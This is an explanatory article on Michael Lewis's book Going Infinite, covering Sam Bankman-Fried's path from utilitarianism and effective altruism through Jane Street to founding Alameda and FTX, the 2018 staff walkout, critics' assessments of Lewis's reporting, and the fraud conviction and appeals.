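# Sam Bankman-Fried and effective altruism in Michael Lewis's Going Infinite

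## What is Going Infinite, and how did Lewis know what he reports?

*Going Infinite: The Rise and Fall of a New Tycoon* is a 2023 book by the American writer Michael Lewis about Sam Bankman-Fried, who started the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and later co-founded FTX, for a time the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange. Lewis worked on Wall Street before he wrote *Liar's Poker*, *Moneyball* and *Flash Boys*. He likes to write about outsiders who see something the experts have missed, and Bankman-Fried seemed to be another. Forbes ranked him as the richest person in the world under thirty, and he said he was making the money to give it away. He followed effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. At first he staffed Alameda with people who shared this belief, and a good part of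 the book is about them.

FTX held its customers' money as well as matching their trades. At first no bank would open accounts for it, so customers wired their dollars to Alameda, where most of the $15 billion they deposited stayed. In *Sam Bankman-Fried, a personal verdict*, an essay for the Washington Post, Lewis (2024) goes through the facts on which the prosecution and defence later agreed. Crypto prices fell steeply in the spring of 2022, and in mid-June lenders asked Alameda to repay roughly $10 billion in loans. Alameda had put much of the borrowed money into private companies whose shares it could not sell quickly, so it repaid the lenders with FTX customers' deposits. When those customers tried to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing.

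A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts in November 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison on 28 March 2024. On 12 June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction and called the government's evidence "robust", according to Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*. Days earlier Bankman-Fried had applied to President Trump for a pardon, as The Straits Times' *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (2026) reported. On 10 September he petitioned the Supreme Court. He asks whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in a trial of this kind and whether an $11 billion forfeiture order is a constitutional fine, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. As of 23 October, the date of EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion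 Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026), the petition was still pending, the government's response was due on 16 November, and there was no date for a decision.

### Four ideas the book relies on

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, counting everyone's equally. Many utilitarians still defend ordinary rules against lying and stealing because they think people who follow them do more good in the long run. Caroline Ellison, Alameda's chief executive and for a time Bankman-Fried's girlfriend, testified that he did not accept that defence and that for him "the only moral rule that mattered was doing whatever would maximize utility".

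Utilitarians can't know in advance how an act will turn out, so they need a way to compare gambles. The usual one is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Ellison told the jury that Bankman-Fried would happily flip a coin that lost him $10 million on tails and won him slightly more on heads. If "slightly more" is $11 million, the flip has an expected value of half of $11 million minus half of $10 million, or $500,000. Most people would refuse because the loss would hurt them more than the gain would please them. Bankman-Fried called himself risk-neutral, meaning that he judged gambles only by their expected value.

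Bankman-Fried applied the same reasoning to the world. Ellison testified that he would accept a coin flip that destroyed the world on tails, so long as heads made it more than twice as good. If the world's present value is 1 and heads raises it to 2.1, the flip has an expected value of 1.05, which is better than not flipping. The same calculation favours each further flip. After ten flips the expected value is about 1.63, but the chance that the world survives is 1 in 1,024. Judge Kaplan read this testimony aloud at the sentencing and called the attitude a leitmotif of the case. He gave the risk that Bankman-Fried would do something similar again as one reason for the length of the sentence.

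Lewis described the origins of effective altruism in *‘Going Infinite’ by Michael Lewis ’82*, an interview with Daugherty (2024) for Princeton's alumni magazine. The Princeton philosopher Peter Singer had argued that people have a duty to give whatever they do not need to live on to those in need. Around 2009, a group of Oxford academics began to live by this argument and recruit others to it. It appealed above all to mathematically minded students. Effective altruists need not be utilitarians, but both tend to add up benefits across strangers.

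The movement's most important advice for Bankman-Fried's story is earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate a large share of the income. Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor can treat 2,000 patients a year at a clinic in a poor country. She could instead earn $500,000 in finance and give the clinic $200,000, enough to hire five local doctors at $40,000 each, who would treat 10,000 patients a year. Her donation achieves much less than it seems to if those doctors would have treated similar patients anyway, but the case for finance gets stronger if somebody else would have filled her post at the clinic, because her direct work would then achieve less than it seems to. The calculation should also include any harm done by the well-paid job itself. The first person Singer knew of who went to Wall Street on this reasoning was Matt Wage, a student in about 2012,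 who joined the trading firm Jane Street.

### How Lewis got his material

The book began in late 2021, when a financier friend who was weighing a major deal with FTX asked Lewis to assess Bankman-Fried. Lewis and Bankman-Fried went for a hike near Lewis's home in Berkeley, California, according to Air Mail's *Going Infinite*, which retells the story from the first chapter. Lewis was charmed. Ricki Heicklen, a former trader who reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk, notes that by his own admission he encouraged the friend to invest without thinking much further. Lewis then asked whether he could come and watch.

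Lewis offered Daugherty two guesses about why Bankman-Fried agreed to cooperate. One was that FTX wanted the approval of American regulators, who read Lewis's books. The other was that Bankman-Fried had read *Moneyball* at ten or eleven, as his father later told Lewis, and had felt that a mind like his might be good for something important. Neither motive would lead him to show Lewis his worst side, but he seems to have hidden very little of his daily life. Lewis travelled with him and had passes and door codes for the company's buildings in the Bahamas. Lewis arrived there on the Friday in November 2022 when Bankman-Fried signed the bankruptcy papers. Nearly everyone else had fled the island, but Lewis found Bankman-Fried's parents, the company psychiatrist and one or two employees. After the authorities confined Bankman-Fried to his parents' house at Stanford, an hour's drive from Lewis's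 home in Berkeley, Lewis could see him more easily than before.

Lewis also quotes from the private writings of Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, including an April 2022 note in which Ellison, unhappy in her job, tried to work out the expected value of leaving it. He had much less information about the money. He did what he called very crude arithmetic on the flows in and out of the two companies and could not account for a couple of billion dollars. He expected the trial to reveal a thief or a secret account, but it revealed neither.

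The most useful material on Alameda's history is a set of interviews that Lewis did before FTX failed. In April 2018 the firm's other managers and about half its staff had walked out. Lewis already thought the episode important, and he tracked them down while Bankman-Fried was still rich. Most had by then taken back their accusations. Bankman-Fried had become a billionaire, so they supposed that he had been right about the risks and they had been too nervous. After the collapse Lewis went back to them, and they had to change their minds again. There is reason for caution with both versions, because they gave each one knowing how things had lately turned out for Bankman-Fried. But unlike anyone who started asking questions after November 2022, Lewis heard the flattering version while people still believed it.

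Lewis says in the Post essay that he started writing on 31 January 2023, and the book came out on 3 October, as jury selection began. Several critics assumed that he had already half-finished an admiring book when FTX collapsed. The reviewer for Fortune (2023) thought that Lewis had tried to adapt his text after discovering that his protagonist was a criminal, and called the result a "Frankenstein of a book". Heicklen likewise dates the start of the writing to spring 2022. If Lewis's date is right, he wrote the whole book knowing that FTX had collapsed, so he was not patching up an old manuscript, but he also can't be excused for having formed his judgements too early to revise them. He told Daugherty that roughly the first six chapters would have been much the same had FTX never collapsed.

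### Was Lewis too trusting?

Many reviewers thought so. The New York Times critic found Lewis "unusually flummoxed by his material" in *Even Michael Lewis Can't Make a Hero Out of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), and a Washington Post headline suggested that he had got too close. The Fortune reviewer thought Bankman-Fried had played Lewis, but still called the access astonishing and the book essential. Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician whose review was published by the Australian Treasury (2023), was among the gentler readers. He considered it fitting that a book about a man who lived by juggling uncertainties should leave a good deal unsettled.

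Heicklen's criticism in Asterisk goes further than the others because she explains how the book could have distorted events without any bad faith. A reporter quotes the people who talk to him, and at FTX these were the naive and the overconfident, while more careful people kept quiet. The talkers are therefore more prominent in the book than they were in the company. The book gives more than a chapter to Natalie Tien, FTX's head of public relations, but only one paragraph to the consultancy M Group, which the finance writer Patrick McKenzie credits with much of Bankman-Fried's good press. It names Nishad Singh, the talkative head of engineering, ninety times, and Gabe Bankman-Fried, who ran the group in charge of his brother's political spending, fourteen times. It portrays Gary Wang, the chief technology officer, as a man who hardly speaks, yet he testified fluently at the trial.

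Heicklen describes her own history with this world. Early in 2022 she left Jane Street for a crypto firm that Bankman-Fried was funding, and the firm dropped her within hours of receiving her list of a few dozen questions about how it was run. She later took a job at a nonprofit that the FTX Foundation funded. She knows the setting well and has some reason to want distance from it. Her counts of names do not depend on her impartiality, but they measure only how much space each person got, and Lewis could mention Singh ninety times and be right about him every time.

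Heicklen's better evidence is a story from Bankman-Fried's internship at Jane Street, because readers can check the arithmetic. Interns there bet against each other for real money, with each intern's losses capped at $100 a day. Bankman-Fried made a bet with another intern on the largest loss that any intern would suffer that day, and he stood to gain if it was above $65. To increase that loss, he paid other interns $1 each to flip coins with him for nearly $100. He flipped four times and won the first three. Lewis presents him as someone who maximises expected value and does not mind whom he embarrasses. But after the first flip, one intern had already lost about $100, the most that anyone could lose. The later flips could add nothing to his winnings on the bet, and each cost him a dollar in expectation. Heicklen credits the columnist Matt Levine with noticing this first. She concludes that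 Bankman-Fried was throwing away expected value to humiliate a rival, and that Lewis accepted his description of himself as a maximiser. She also suspects that the anecdote mixes up several trading-floor stories, but either way Lewis repeated it without checking the arithmetic.

She makes the same complaint about the probabilities Bankman-Fried attached to so many of his statements. When $4 million of the cryptocurrency Ripple went missing in Alameda's early days, he said there was an 80 per cent chance it would turn up. Lewis reports the number and does not ask where it came from. A forecast in percentages sounds candid because it admits doubt, but it is also very hard to prove that such a forecast is a lie.

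Lewis has answered his critics several times. On the Freakonomics podcast he said he had deliberately let the people in the book investigate Bankman-Fried in his place. The main investigator was FTX's chief operating officer. After the collapse she found that she had not understood how her own company worked, and she began looking for evidence to give the prosecutors. This works well as storytelling, but it does not answer Heicklen's objection, because an inquiry run by insiders is limited to those who were willing to take part.

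Lewis defended his sympathy for Bankman-Fried to Daugherty. He said the employees who had lost savings and reputations were mostly sad and did not think Bankman-Fried was evil at heart, unlike people who knew the affair only from Twitter. He considered five to eight years a fair sentence. He also doubted the three colleagues who had testified under plea deals. He had been around them in the months before the collapse, when they bought houses, took holidays and seemed untroubled, and he found it implausible that guilt had been tormenting them. His having been there gives this impression some weight, but he writes in the book that as late as the end of October 2022 he had no inkling of anything wrong, so his sense of what they were feeling was not a reliable guide to what they knew.

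Lewis gives his fullest defence in the Post essay, published a week before a new edition of the book. He had wanted readers to act as jurors and reach a verdict more complicated than guilty or innocent. He argues that some facts still fit badly with a plain story of theft: Bankman-Fried lobbied to have American regulators supervise him, hid no fortune for himself and did not run to Dubai. Lewis also emphasises the repayments. By May 2024 the managers of the bankruptcy had found enough to pay creditors at least 118 cents on the dollar.

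That last argument is weaker than it sounds. EconoTimes explains that the bankruptcy court valued each customer's holdings at their prices on 11 November 2022. Lewis himself notes that Solana, one of the tokens in FTX's estate, rose from about $10 at the end of that year to $150 eighteen months later. The rise added to the estate's value, but customers who had left Solana on the exchange could claim only the November 2022 price. The repayments also make no legal difference to Bankman-Fried's guilt. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes the appeals court's ruling that he had defrauded customers "as soon as" he transferred their money to Alameda, however firmly he believed that he could return it.

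Lewis's claim that nobody guessed the crime is better supported. Plenty of people thought something was fishy between FTX and Alameda, and a homeless friend of Heicklen's told her in January 2022 that it had to be fraud. But investors, regulators and reporters mostly suspected that Alameda was getting an unfair trading advantage, and Lewis knows of no one who said it was holding the customers' deposits. He told Daugherty he wished he had asked where the money was. Lewis thought Bankman-Fried would probably have lied, but might have simply told him.

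## How did Bankman-Fried come to effective altruism and Jane Street?

Lewis traces Bankman-Fried's altruism to a childhood with few ordinary pleasures. His parents taught law at Stanford and leaned towards consequentialism, a family of moral theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their results. When his mother took him to an amusement park, he watched her instead of enjoying the rides, and finally asked whether she was having fun. Another time, on a walk, he asked what her new paper was about. She tried to put him off, but he persisted, and by the end of the walk he had made better points than the paper's academic reviewers. When he was in seventh grade, she came home and found him crying because he was so bored.

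Bankman-Fried seems to have reached utilitarian conclusions without much struggle. He told Lewis that the idea that other people mattered less than he did "felt like a stretch". *This Is Effective Altruism?* (2023), a review of the book in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, quotes another remark, that it would have been "shooting too low" to think only about what affected himself, and neither remark mentions pity. In an early piece of writing, he listed the reasons murder is usually bad: it distresses the victim's family and friends, wastes the food and education that society has put into a person, and takes away a life in which the victim had invested a lot. He thought none of these applied to abortion, so it did not matter to him whether anyone called abortion murder.

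An online profile in *Contemporary Utilitarians* quotes Bankman-Fried describing himself as a "total, act, hedonistic" utilitarian. A total utilitarian wants the largest sum of everyone's welfare. An act utilitarian judges each act by its consequences rather than by whether it follows a good rule. This fits what Ellison told the jury about him. A hedonistic utilitarian counts only pleasure and suffering as welfare.

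According to the same profile, he took up utilitarianism spontaneously at about twelve. That can't be quite right, because in April 2022, seven months before FTX failed, he told Wiblin (2022), the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that his parents had been interested in it since long before he was born. He said he had explored it online as a boy and was a utilitarian "in theory", but did nothing about it, partly because acting on it looked hard and scary.

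### MacAskill's argument

Bankman-Fried studied physics at MIT, where lectures bored him so much that Lewis compares the feeling to physical pain. Two years of classes and a summer helping researchers put him off an academic career, and he had no other plan. In the autumn of 2012, he unexpectedly heard from Will Crouch, a 25-year-old philosophy lecturer at Oxford who later took the surname MacAskill. MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, had recently helped set up 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, and was touring universities to recruit for the cause. In Lewis's account, he made his case to Bankman-Fried and a small group of Harvard students.

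The argument starts from the charity's name, 80,000 Hours. That is how long somebody works over 40 years, at 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year. MacAskill asked the students how a person who wanted to do good should spend those hours. He wanted a numerical answer and suggested that they count the lives they would save.

The next step is that money can save lives as well as labour can. The venture capital firm Sequoia, which had invested in FTX, commissioned a profile of Bankman-Fried from the journalist Adam Fisher and later removed it from its website. An extract survives as *Sequoia Capital on how William MacAskill and Sam Bankman-Fried met* (2022), in which MacAskill puts the cost of saving a life in the developing world at $2,000. At that cost, someone who gave away $100,000 a year for 40 years would save 2,000 people, or about one for each 40-hour week worked. A student who doubted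 that she could save a life every week through direct work would then have a reason to seek a high salary and earn to give.

The profile extends the calculation to a trillion dollars saving half a billion people. This assumes that saving a life would still cost $2,000, but the cost would rise because donors would use up the cheapest ways of saving lives long before they had spent a trillion dollars.

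MacAskill (2014) later defended a bolder version in an academic paper, arguing that it is often better to pursue philanthropy through a well-paid but morally controversial career than through a badly paid and innocuous one. He considers only a person's altruistic reasons, not what people are obliged to do or what they should do after weighing everything.

Lewis writes that the argument "struck Sam as simply right". He can present this as a matter of logic because Bankman-Fried already accepted the premise that most people resist, that strangers count as much as oneself, and had only to do the arithmetic. This account also fits Lewis's portrait of a man who felt nothing in the presence of art and found religion absurd. Lewis explains Bankman-Fried's veganism the same way, saying that he thought the arguments through and decided they were correct, without being prompted by guilt or empathy.

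Bankman-Fried gave Wiblin a messier account of how he stopped eating meat. He said that Peter Singer had given him the idea and that he had ignored it. At MIT he and a friend agreed that they couldn't justify eating animals, but for most of his first year he would think about what to eat and then get a cheeseburger. By the end of that year he was perhaps 20 per cent vegetarian. One night, as he was eating tofu, a friend asked whether he was a vegetarian now. He said yes, although he had eaten a burger for lunch, and by his account he never ate meat again. He had agreed with the argument for months, but he gave up meat when he began to see himself as someone who didn't eat it and no longer had to decide at every meal. So his agreement with MacAskill may not be enough to explain what he did next.

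### A lunch, a talk and a forum

Accounts of the meeting agree that it took place in or around Cambridge, Massachusetts, but differ on the details. Bankman-Fried told Wiblin that MacAskill had emailed to suggest lunch before a talk, and that neither of them could remember how the email came about. MacAskill gave his version to two podcasters in the spring of 2024. In Greenberg's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), he also describes a lunch and a talk, "either at Harvard or MIT", and says that someone had put them in touch. In Fisher's profile, MacAskill visits MIT and makes his pitch at a café table beside a bright yellow sunshade, and Bankman-Fried replies, "Yep. That makes sense." This version is the most vivid but probably the least reliable, because an investor in FTX paid for the profile.

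It matters little whether Harvard or MIT hosted the talk, since they are neighbours. The year is a little less certain than Lewis suggests. Wiblin thought the meeting happened in Bankman-Fried's second or third year, while the biographical entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, puts it in his third. MacAskill gives 2012, as Lewis does, but his memory for dates is not very good. In the same interview, he puts both the founding of Alameda and the walkout there about a year too early.

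Lewis portrays Bankman-Fried as adrift until he hears MacAskill's argument, but MacAskill remembers a student who was already active in vegan advocacy and was considering politics and journalism as well as earning to give. They enjoyed discussing technical points in moral philosophy. About six months later they met again at a vegan conference, where Bankman-Fried said he had an internship at Jane Street. This impressed MacAskill, who was used to students who nodded along and then did nothing.

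In between, Bankman-Fried had checked the argument with animal welfare organisations. MacAskill told Harris, in *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*, that Bankman-Fried asked them whether they would rather have his time or his money, and that they chose the money. Bankman-Fried had already told Wiblin the same story about one of them, The Humane League, which answered, "Definitely your donations." He is more careful in these accounts than in the Chronicle's summary of the book, which says he "bought in instantly". He was also thinking mainly about farm animals, so the number he hoped to maximise was probably not the number of human lives.

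MacAskill accepts that he was Bankman-Fried's first in-person contact with the movement, although by 2024 he had good reason to play down his part. But Bankman-Fried had probably come across earning to give before they met. From about 2011 he had been reading and posting on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. According to the EA Forum's *Felicifia* page, Felicifia's members discussed earning to give, the welfare of wild animals and other ideas that later became central to effective altruism. In one thread, *how easy/hard is it to get rich and give?*, a member hoped to get rich and fund research into whether insects can suffer, and another warned that anyone who aimed to give away millions would need a lot of luck. *History of Earning to Give II* traces the full development of earning to give to a 2006 essay by Brian Tomasik, who also wrote on Felicifia.

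An anonymous commenter on the EA Forum later went through Bankman-Fried's old posts and found that one of Felicifia's founders had explained earning to give to him in July 2012, at least two months before MacAskill got in touch. The commenter wanted to discredit the founder in a quarrel about FTX, and a moderator called the comment an unnecessary personal attack. But the founder did not dispute the exchange, and replied only that they had not been aware of it, having reread just a fraction of the posts since learning who wrote them.

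Bankman-Fried told Wiblin that the Felicifia forum had started to introduce him to people who later joined the effective altruism movement. He called the lunch with MacAskill his "first real formal introduction". The EA Forum's page slightly overstates Felicifia's role when it says that he credits it with introducing him to the effective altruism community.

If Bankman-Fried had been a utilitarian since childhood and had known about earning to give since July, MacAskill did not give him a new belief. Bankman-Fried agreed with Wiblin's suggestion that the main effect had been to make him ask what his moral views implied for his career. He had been "pretty lost", and MacAskill and a colleague at 80,000 Hours talked him through several options. He also said that he became part of the community at that meeting. He had given up meat in much the same way, accepting the reasoning for some time before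 he joined the people who acted on it.

It is harder to say whether the meeting sent him to Wall Street. He told Wiblin that an MIT physics student with no idea what to do was the classic recruit for a trading firm, and some of his friends had already interned at such firms. He might therefore have gone into trading anyway, in which case MacAskill's argument changed only what he planned to do with the money. But according to the EA Forum's entry, he had been considering a job with an animal welfare organisation, which he might have taken if not for MacAskill's argument.

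### Jane Street

Jane Street is a New York firm that trades with its own money and relies heavily on quantitative methods. Bankman-Fried was following the example of Matt Wage, who had already gone there to earn to give. The trading firms tested applicants with puzzles and betting games, and Lewis reports that one of Jane Street's rivals stopped the process midway because Bankman-Fried was so far ahead of everyone else. The games suited him because he preferred having to estimate the odds and then guess. He didn't much care for chess, where a player could in theory calculate the best move.

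As an intern, he made the bet on the day's largest intern loss that Heicklen analyzed in Asterisk. In effect, he paid $65 for a contract that would pay him the largest amount any intern lost that day, up to the $100 limit. He could expect to break even if $65 was a fair estimate of that loss, but he could also drive the loss up. For example, he could pay another intern $1 to flip a coin with him for $99. If he won the flip, the other intern would be down $98, and the contract would pay $98, a profit of $33. If he lost, he would be down $100, and the contract would pay $100, a profit of $35. On average, he would make $34 on the contract. Subtracting the $1 he paid to arrange the otherwise fair flip leaves an expected profit of $33.

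Once somebody has lost $98, Bankman-Fried loses an expected $1 on each further flip, the dollar he pays to arrange it. Heicklen counts four flips in all, while Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who worked at Jane Street at the same time, counts three. Bankman-Fried therefore gave away two or three dollars of expected profit after he had already won the most he could from the bet.

Matt Levine and his readers pointed out that Bankman-Fried could have improved even the first flip by paying two other interns to flip against each other. A risk-neutral trader wouldn't mind staking his own money, but Mowshowitz noticed that if Bankman-Fried had lost the flip, the intern on the other side of the contract could have argued that Bankman-Fried's winnings on it reduced his loss for the day. The loss and the payout would then depend on each other, and the only consistent figure for the loss is $82.50. Bankman-Fried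 would have made $17.50 on the contract instead of $35, cutting the scheme's expected value by about a quarter.

Heicklen thinks that the two or three dollars, a small sum, went towards a reputation for humiliating anyone who competed with Bankman-Fried. If so, the reputation didn't help him with his managers, who told him that even the second flip was one too many. Bankman-Fried told Lewis that he had to choose between making people feel better and "proving my point". Mowshowitz objects that there was soon nothing left to prove, and that Bankman-Fried was choosing to make the other intern feel worse. Mowshowitz's reading explains the later flips better than Lewis's picture of a maximiser.

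His managers thought he needed to learn to read people. He thought he read them well enough but they could not read him, so he practised facial expressions that did not come naturally.

He also learned how information moves prices. The Brazilian stock market fell whenever Brazil won a World Cup match, because traders thought a victory would help President Dilma Rousseff, whom many believed to be corrupt, win re-election. A trader who understood this could profit from a football score. In November 2016 the firm tried to profit from the American presidential election in a similar way, by working out the result before the rest of the market. In Lewis's account, Bankman-Fried ended that night convinced that Jane Street was not trying to make as much as it could. He told Wiblin that over the years he had come to think markets were "hilariously inefficient" at times, and that people gave up too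 easily on profits that looked too large to be real.

Bankman-Fried gave money away while he was at Jane Street. MacAskill did not know how much, but told Greenberg that it was plausibly half his income. Most of it went to animal welfare, and some to 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central organisations. In 2016 he took the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to donate a share of one's income. He had become loyal to the movement as well as to the argument behind it. Mowshowitz remembers having him to dinner, where he ate nothing and tried to persuade his host to break with a writer who had criticised effective altruism, because the criticism hurt the cause.

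### Why he left

According to Lewis, Bankman-Fried left Jane Street in 2017 because he had found something more lucrative. As the Chronicle summarises it, he thought his pay there might eventually reach $75 million a year, but that he could make $1 million a day from cryptocurrency. That would be $365 million a year, nearly five times as much, which by MacAskill's reasoning would save nearly five times as many lives.

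Bankman-Fried gave Wiblin a different reason for leaving Jane Street. For the first time in three and a half years, he had sat down to list the ten most promising things he could do with his life and estimate the expected value of each. He stopped after about two minutes and three entries because he could see that several options would come out roughly equal and he had little confidence in any of the figures. He took this as a reason to leave, since he already knew how good Jane Street was and could find out about the others only by trying them.

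He was after what economists call the value of information. Suppose that staying at Jane Street is worth 10, and that another job is equally likely to be worth 0 or 20. The new job's expected value is also 10. But if he can try it without losing much and come back if it fails, he gets 20 half the time and 10 the other half, an average of 15. This depends on his being able to return to Jane Street or find something else as good. It also works best for jobs whose value becomes clear quickly. He told Wiblin that politics might take fifteen years to judge, but that he would learn a great deal from a month of crypto trading.

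But at the time, on a walk in the park, Bankman-Fried told Mowshowitz that he was leaving Jane Street to run CEA or help run it. Mowshowitz was confused because he thought Jane Street was a better fit, but he could see the case for the move and wished him luck. Later he read in *Going Infinite* that Bankman-Fried had travelled to Boston in his last weeks at the firm to tell Gary Wang about a plan to make a billion dollars trading crypto, and he concluded that Bankman-Fried had lied to his face.

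It may have been a half-truth. Bankman-Fried did work at CEA, though only for a month or two, and a trader who thinks he has found a very profitable trade has an obvious motive to hide it from another trader. The Boston trip casts more doubt on what he told Wiblin. If Lewis has the order of events right, Bankman-Fried was already recruiting for one of his options when he left Jane Street, so he did not have an open mind about several equal ones. CEA and the crypto plan were also less separate than they sounded in the park. Tara Mac Aulay, who was running CEA and counted Bankman-Fried among her biggest donors, had been trading crypto on her laptop.

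## Why did effective altruists build Alameda, and why did half of them leave in 2018?

Lewis credits Mac Aulay with the idea for Alameda. Her success with a handful of crypto trades a week persuaded Bankman-Fried that a fund trading crypto the way Jane Street traded everything else might make a billion dollars. According to Semafor's *Charity-linked money launched Sam Bankman-Fried’s empire* (2022), the plan came out of conversations among effective altruists about the quickest way to raise money for the movement. Mac Aulay and Bankman-Fried started the firm in Berkeley in the autumn of 2017, soon after he left Jane Street.

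They planned to make money by arbitrage, buying an asset where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, for a near-riskless profit. Bitcoin cost more in Japan and South Korea than in the United States. Suppose a coin sells for $10,000 in New York and $11,000 in Seoul. A trader who buys it in New York and sells it in Seoul makes $1,000, but in Korean won, and he can't keep repeating the trade unless he can convert the won back into dollars. Getting large sums out of South Korea was hard. Bankman-Fried thought about filling a jumbo jet with South Koreans, each carrying $10,000 worth of won, and flying them to a small island off Japan. He estimated that he would need about 10,000 passengers a day, carrying $100 million between them, and that the central bank would soon stop the flights.

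Alameda's real methods were also improvised. According to *How EA is portrayed in Going Infinite*, a reader's summary of the book, the firm sent money to effective altruists in particular countries, who transferred it back. DL News' *‘Manipulative’ SBF led Alameda’s co-founder to quit in 2018* reports that the traders also used XRP, the cryptocurrency associated with Ripple, to collect their profits from Korean exchanges.

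### Staff and money

Crypto markets never close, so Bankman-Fried needed at least five more traders to have two people awake at all hours. He also needed programmers to replace Mac Aulay's few trades a week with a million a day. He hired about twenty effective altruists. Most were in their twenties, only one had traded in financial markets, and most, in Lewis's words, "neither knew nor cared about crypto".

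Bankman-Fried preferred effective altruists to experienced traders because he needed employees he could trust. Any employee could press a button and send the firm's coins to a private account, and nobody would know who had done it. Lewis writes that no Wall Street firm could generate the trust needed to run such a business, but that effective altruism could. People who plan to give their money away have little reason to steal it from colleagues who will give it to much the same causes. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* quotes Naia Bouscal, one of the firm's software engineers, describing the recruiting pitch as "this is an EA thing." The founders planned to donate half the profits, and many of the executives planned to donate most of their salaries too. Mac Aulay told Lewis that Bankman-Fried wanted everyone to work 18-hour days and give up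 anything like a normal life.

The firm began with about half a million dollars left from Bankman-Fried's Jane Street bonus. Crypto investors outside the movement did not take the founders seriously, but the founders had raised $25 million by the end of December. By then, Gary Wang had also written a whole trading system more or less by himself. In Lewis's account, Alameda made half a million dollars a day in January 2018 on about $40 million of capital. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an effective altruist, then lent it another $130 million.

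Semafor and TIME put Tallinn's loan at $110 million and also report $6 million from Luke Ding, a former currency trader. Tallinn lent ether, a cryptocurrency whose dollar price changed daily, so the two figures for his loan may be the value of the same coins at different times.

The profit figures are harder to reconcile. Semafor's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s hedge fund was always a disaster* (2022) cites internal Alameda documents, including a spreadsheet that estimated daily profits at about $17,000 in November and $133,000 by January, far below Lewis's half a million. Yet the same documents put total profits for the first four months at $15 million, which Alameda could hardly have reached at those daily rates. Bouscal told TIME that the staff did not know how much money they had.

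### Four complaints

Alameda started losing money almost as soon as it had Tallinn's. Lewis reports that its trading system lost about $14 million in February, or half a million a day, and that some millions more simply vanished. That spring Bankman-Fried compiled a post-mortem that put the losses at $20 million within a month, and Semafor lists what went into them:

- $2.5 million because the price of ether fell while Alameda was selling Tallinn's coins, and it had not hedged properly against a fall
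- at least $3 million on coins that it misplaced and recovered after their price had dropped
- $3 million on a bet against bitcoin and in favour of other tokens
- $9 million in interest
- a $2.2 million fee to Tallinn

More than half of this was the cost of borrowing. According to the documents, the lenders charged 43 per cent. If that was an annual rate, $116 million of loans would cost a little over $4 million a month, so the $9 million probably covers about two months. Bankman-Fried called the interest a small price to pay when it was easy to make 1 per cent a day. On those assumptions he was right, because Alameda needed to earn only about 0.12 per cent a day to cover it. But the firm owed roughly $137,000 a day even when it made nothing, so it was expensive to stop trading and look for mistakes.

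The managers wanted to stop. Ben West, one of the five people on the management team, told Lewis that the prospect of losing a couple of hundred million dollars that would otherwise have gone into solving the world's problems "felt pretty high stakes". Bankman-Fried answered that crypto markets would not stay inefficient for long and that Alameda should make what it could before then. His colleagues had reason to worry, because he could not estimate the expected value of a trading strategy without knowing whether it had made money so far, and the firm's records were too poor to show this.

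The missing XRP was the clearest example. An employee noticed that about $4 million worth had disappeared, and Alameda stopped trading for two weeks to look for it but did not find it. Bankman-Fried put the chance of finding it at 80 per cent, so he wanted to keep counting 80 per cent of it as an asset. A trader could reasonably use that figure, $3.2 million, in his own planning, but lenders who saw it on a balance sheet would not have known that the coins were missing. His colleagues told him that if the XRP never came back, no one would think the 80 per cent had been reasonable, and the investors would accuse them of fraud. Lewis writes that this sort of argument annoyed Bankman-Fried, who hated the way people judged uncertain situations in black and white once they knew the outcome. Mac Aulay, whose worry was more practical, asked how Alameda could pass an audit when it was missing a tenth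 of its transactions.

Modelbot, the firm's automated trading program, frightened them more. Bankman-Fried wanted it to look for price gaps in nearly 500 tokens on some thirty exchanges. CoinDesk's *Sam Bankman-Fried Lost Half a Million Dollars Every Day After Alameda Launched* (2023) notes that Modelbot made no distinction between bitcoin and very thinly traded coins. An obscure coin may seem to cost 5 per cent more on one exchange than on another, but if it has few buyers there, the price will fall as soon as the program tries to sell a large amount. The program could repeat that mistake thousands of times before anyone noticed. One employee told Lewis that Alameda might have lost all its money in an hour.

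Mac Aulay argued with Bankman-Fried one evening until he accepted a compromise. He could run Modelbot as long as he and at least one other person watched it, and he would turn it off if it started to lose money. She told Lewis that as soon as she went home, he turned Modelbot on and fell asleep. Lewis writes that from that moment the management team gave up on ever trusting him. This is the most damaging story in the chapter because Bankman-Fried broke a promise, whereas in the argument about the XRP he could say he had made an honest estimate.

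Mowshowitz, who traded crypto himself, can't see why Alameda did not test its trading program in the usual way. That would have meant letting it trade tiny amounts with people watching, checking that it ended up with more money than it started with, and then raising the limits. Alameda's poor records may be part of the answer. In a Wall Street Journal report that appeared as Fox Business' *Early Alameda staffers quit after battling Sam Bankman-Fried over risk, compliance concerns*, former employees said they had feared that the firm could not keep track of all the program's trades. If so, even a small test might not have shown whether the program worked. They had proposed proper systems for risk and accounting, but Bankman-Fried had resisted because controls would slow the trading down.

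The last complaint was about ownership. Bankman-Fried owned all of Alameda, and everyone else had only promises of shares later. TIME saw a document showing that early executives believed he had gone back on an agreement that would have left him with 40 per cent control. West has written that he is more than 80 per cent confident that the story is more complicated. He had agreed an amount of equity with Bankman-Fried but left after about three months, before the agreement was put in writing. Alameda could have given him nothing, but it paid him the cash value of the shares at its latest valuation, which he thought was at least as fair as what an ordinary start-up would have done. His case does not settle what Bankman-Fried had promised Mac Aulay. But because Bankman-Fried was the sole owner, his managers could not outvote him and could remove him only by persuading him to leave.

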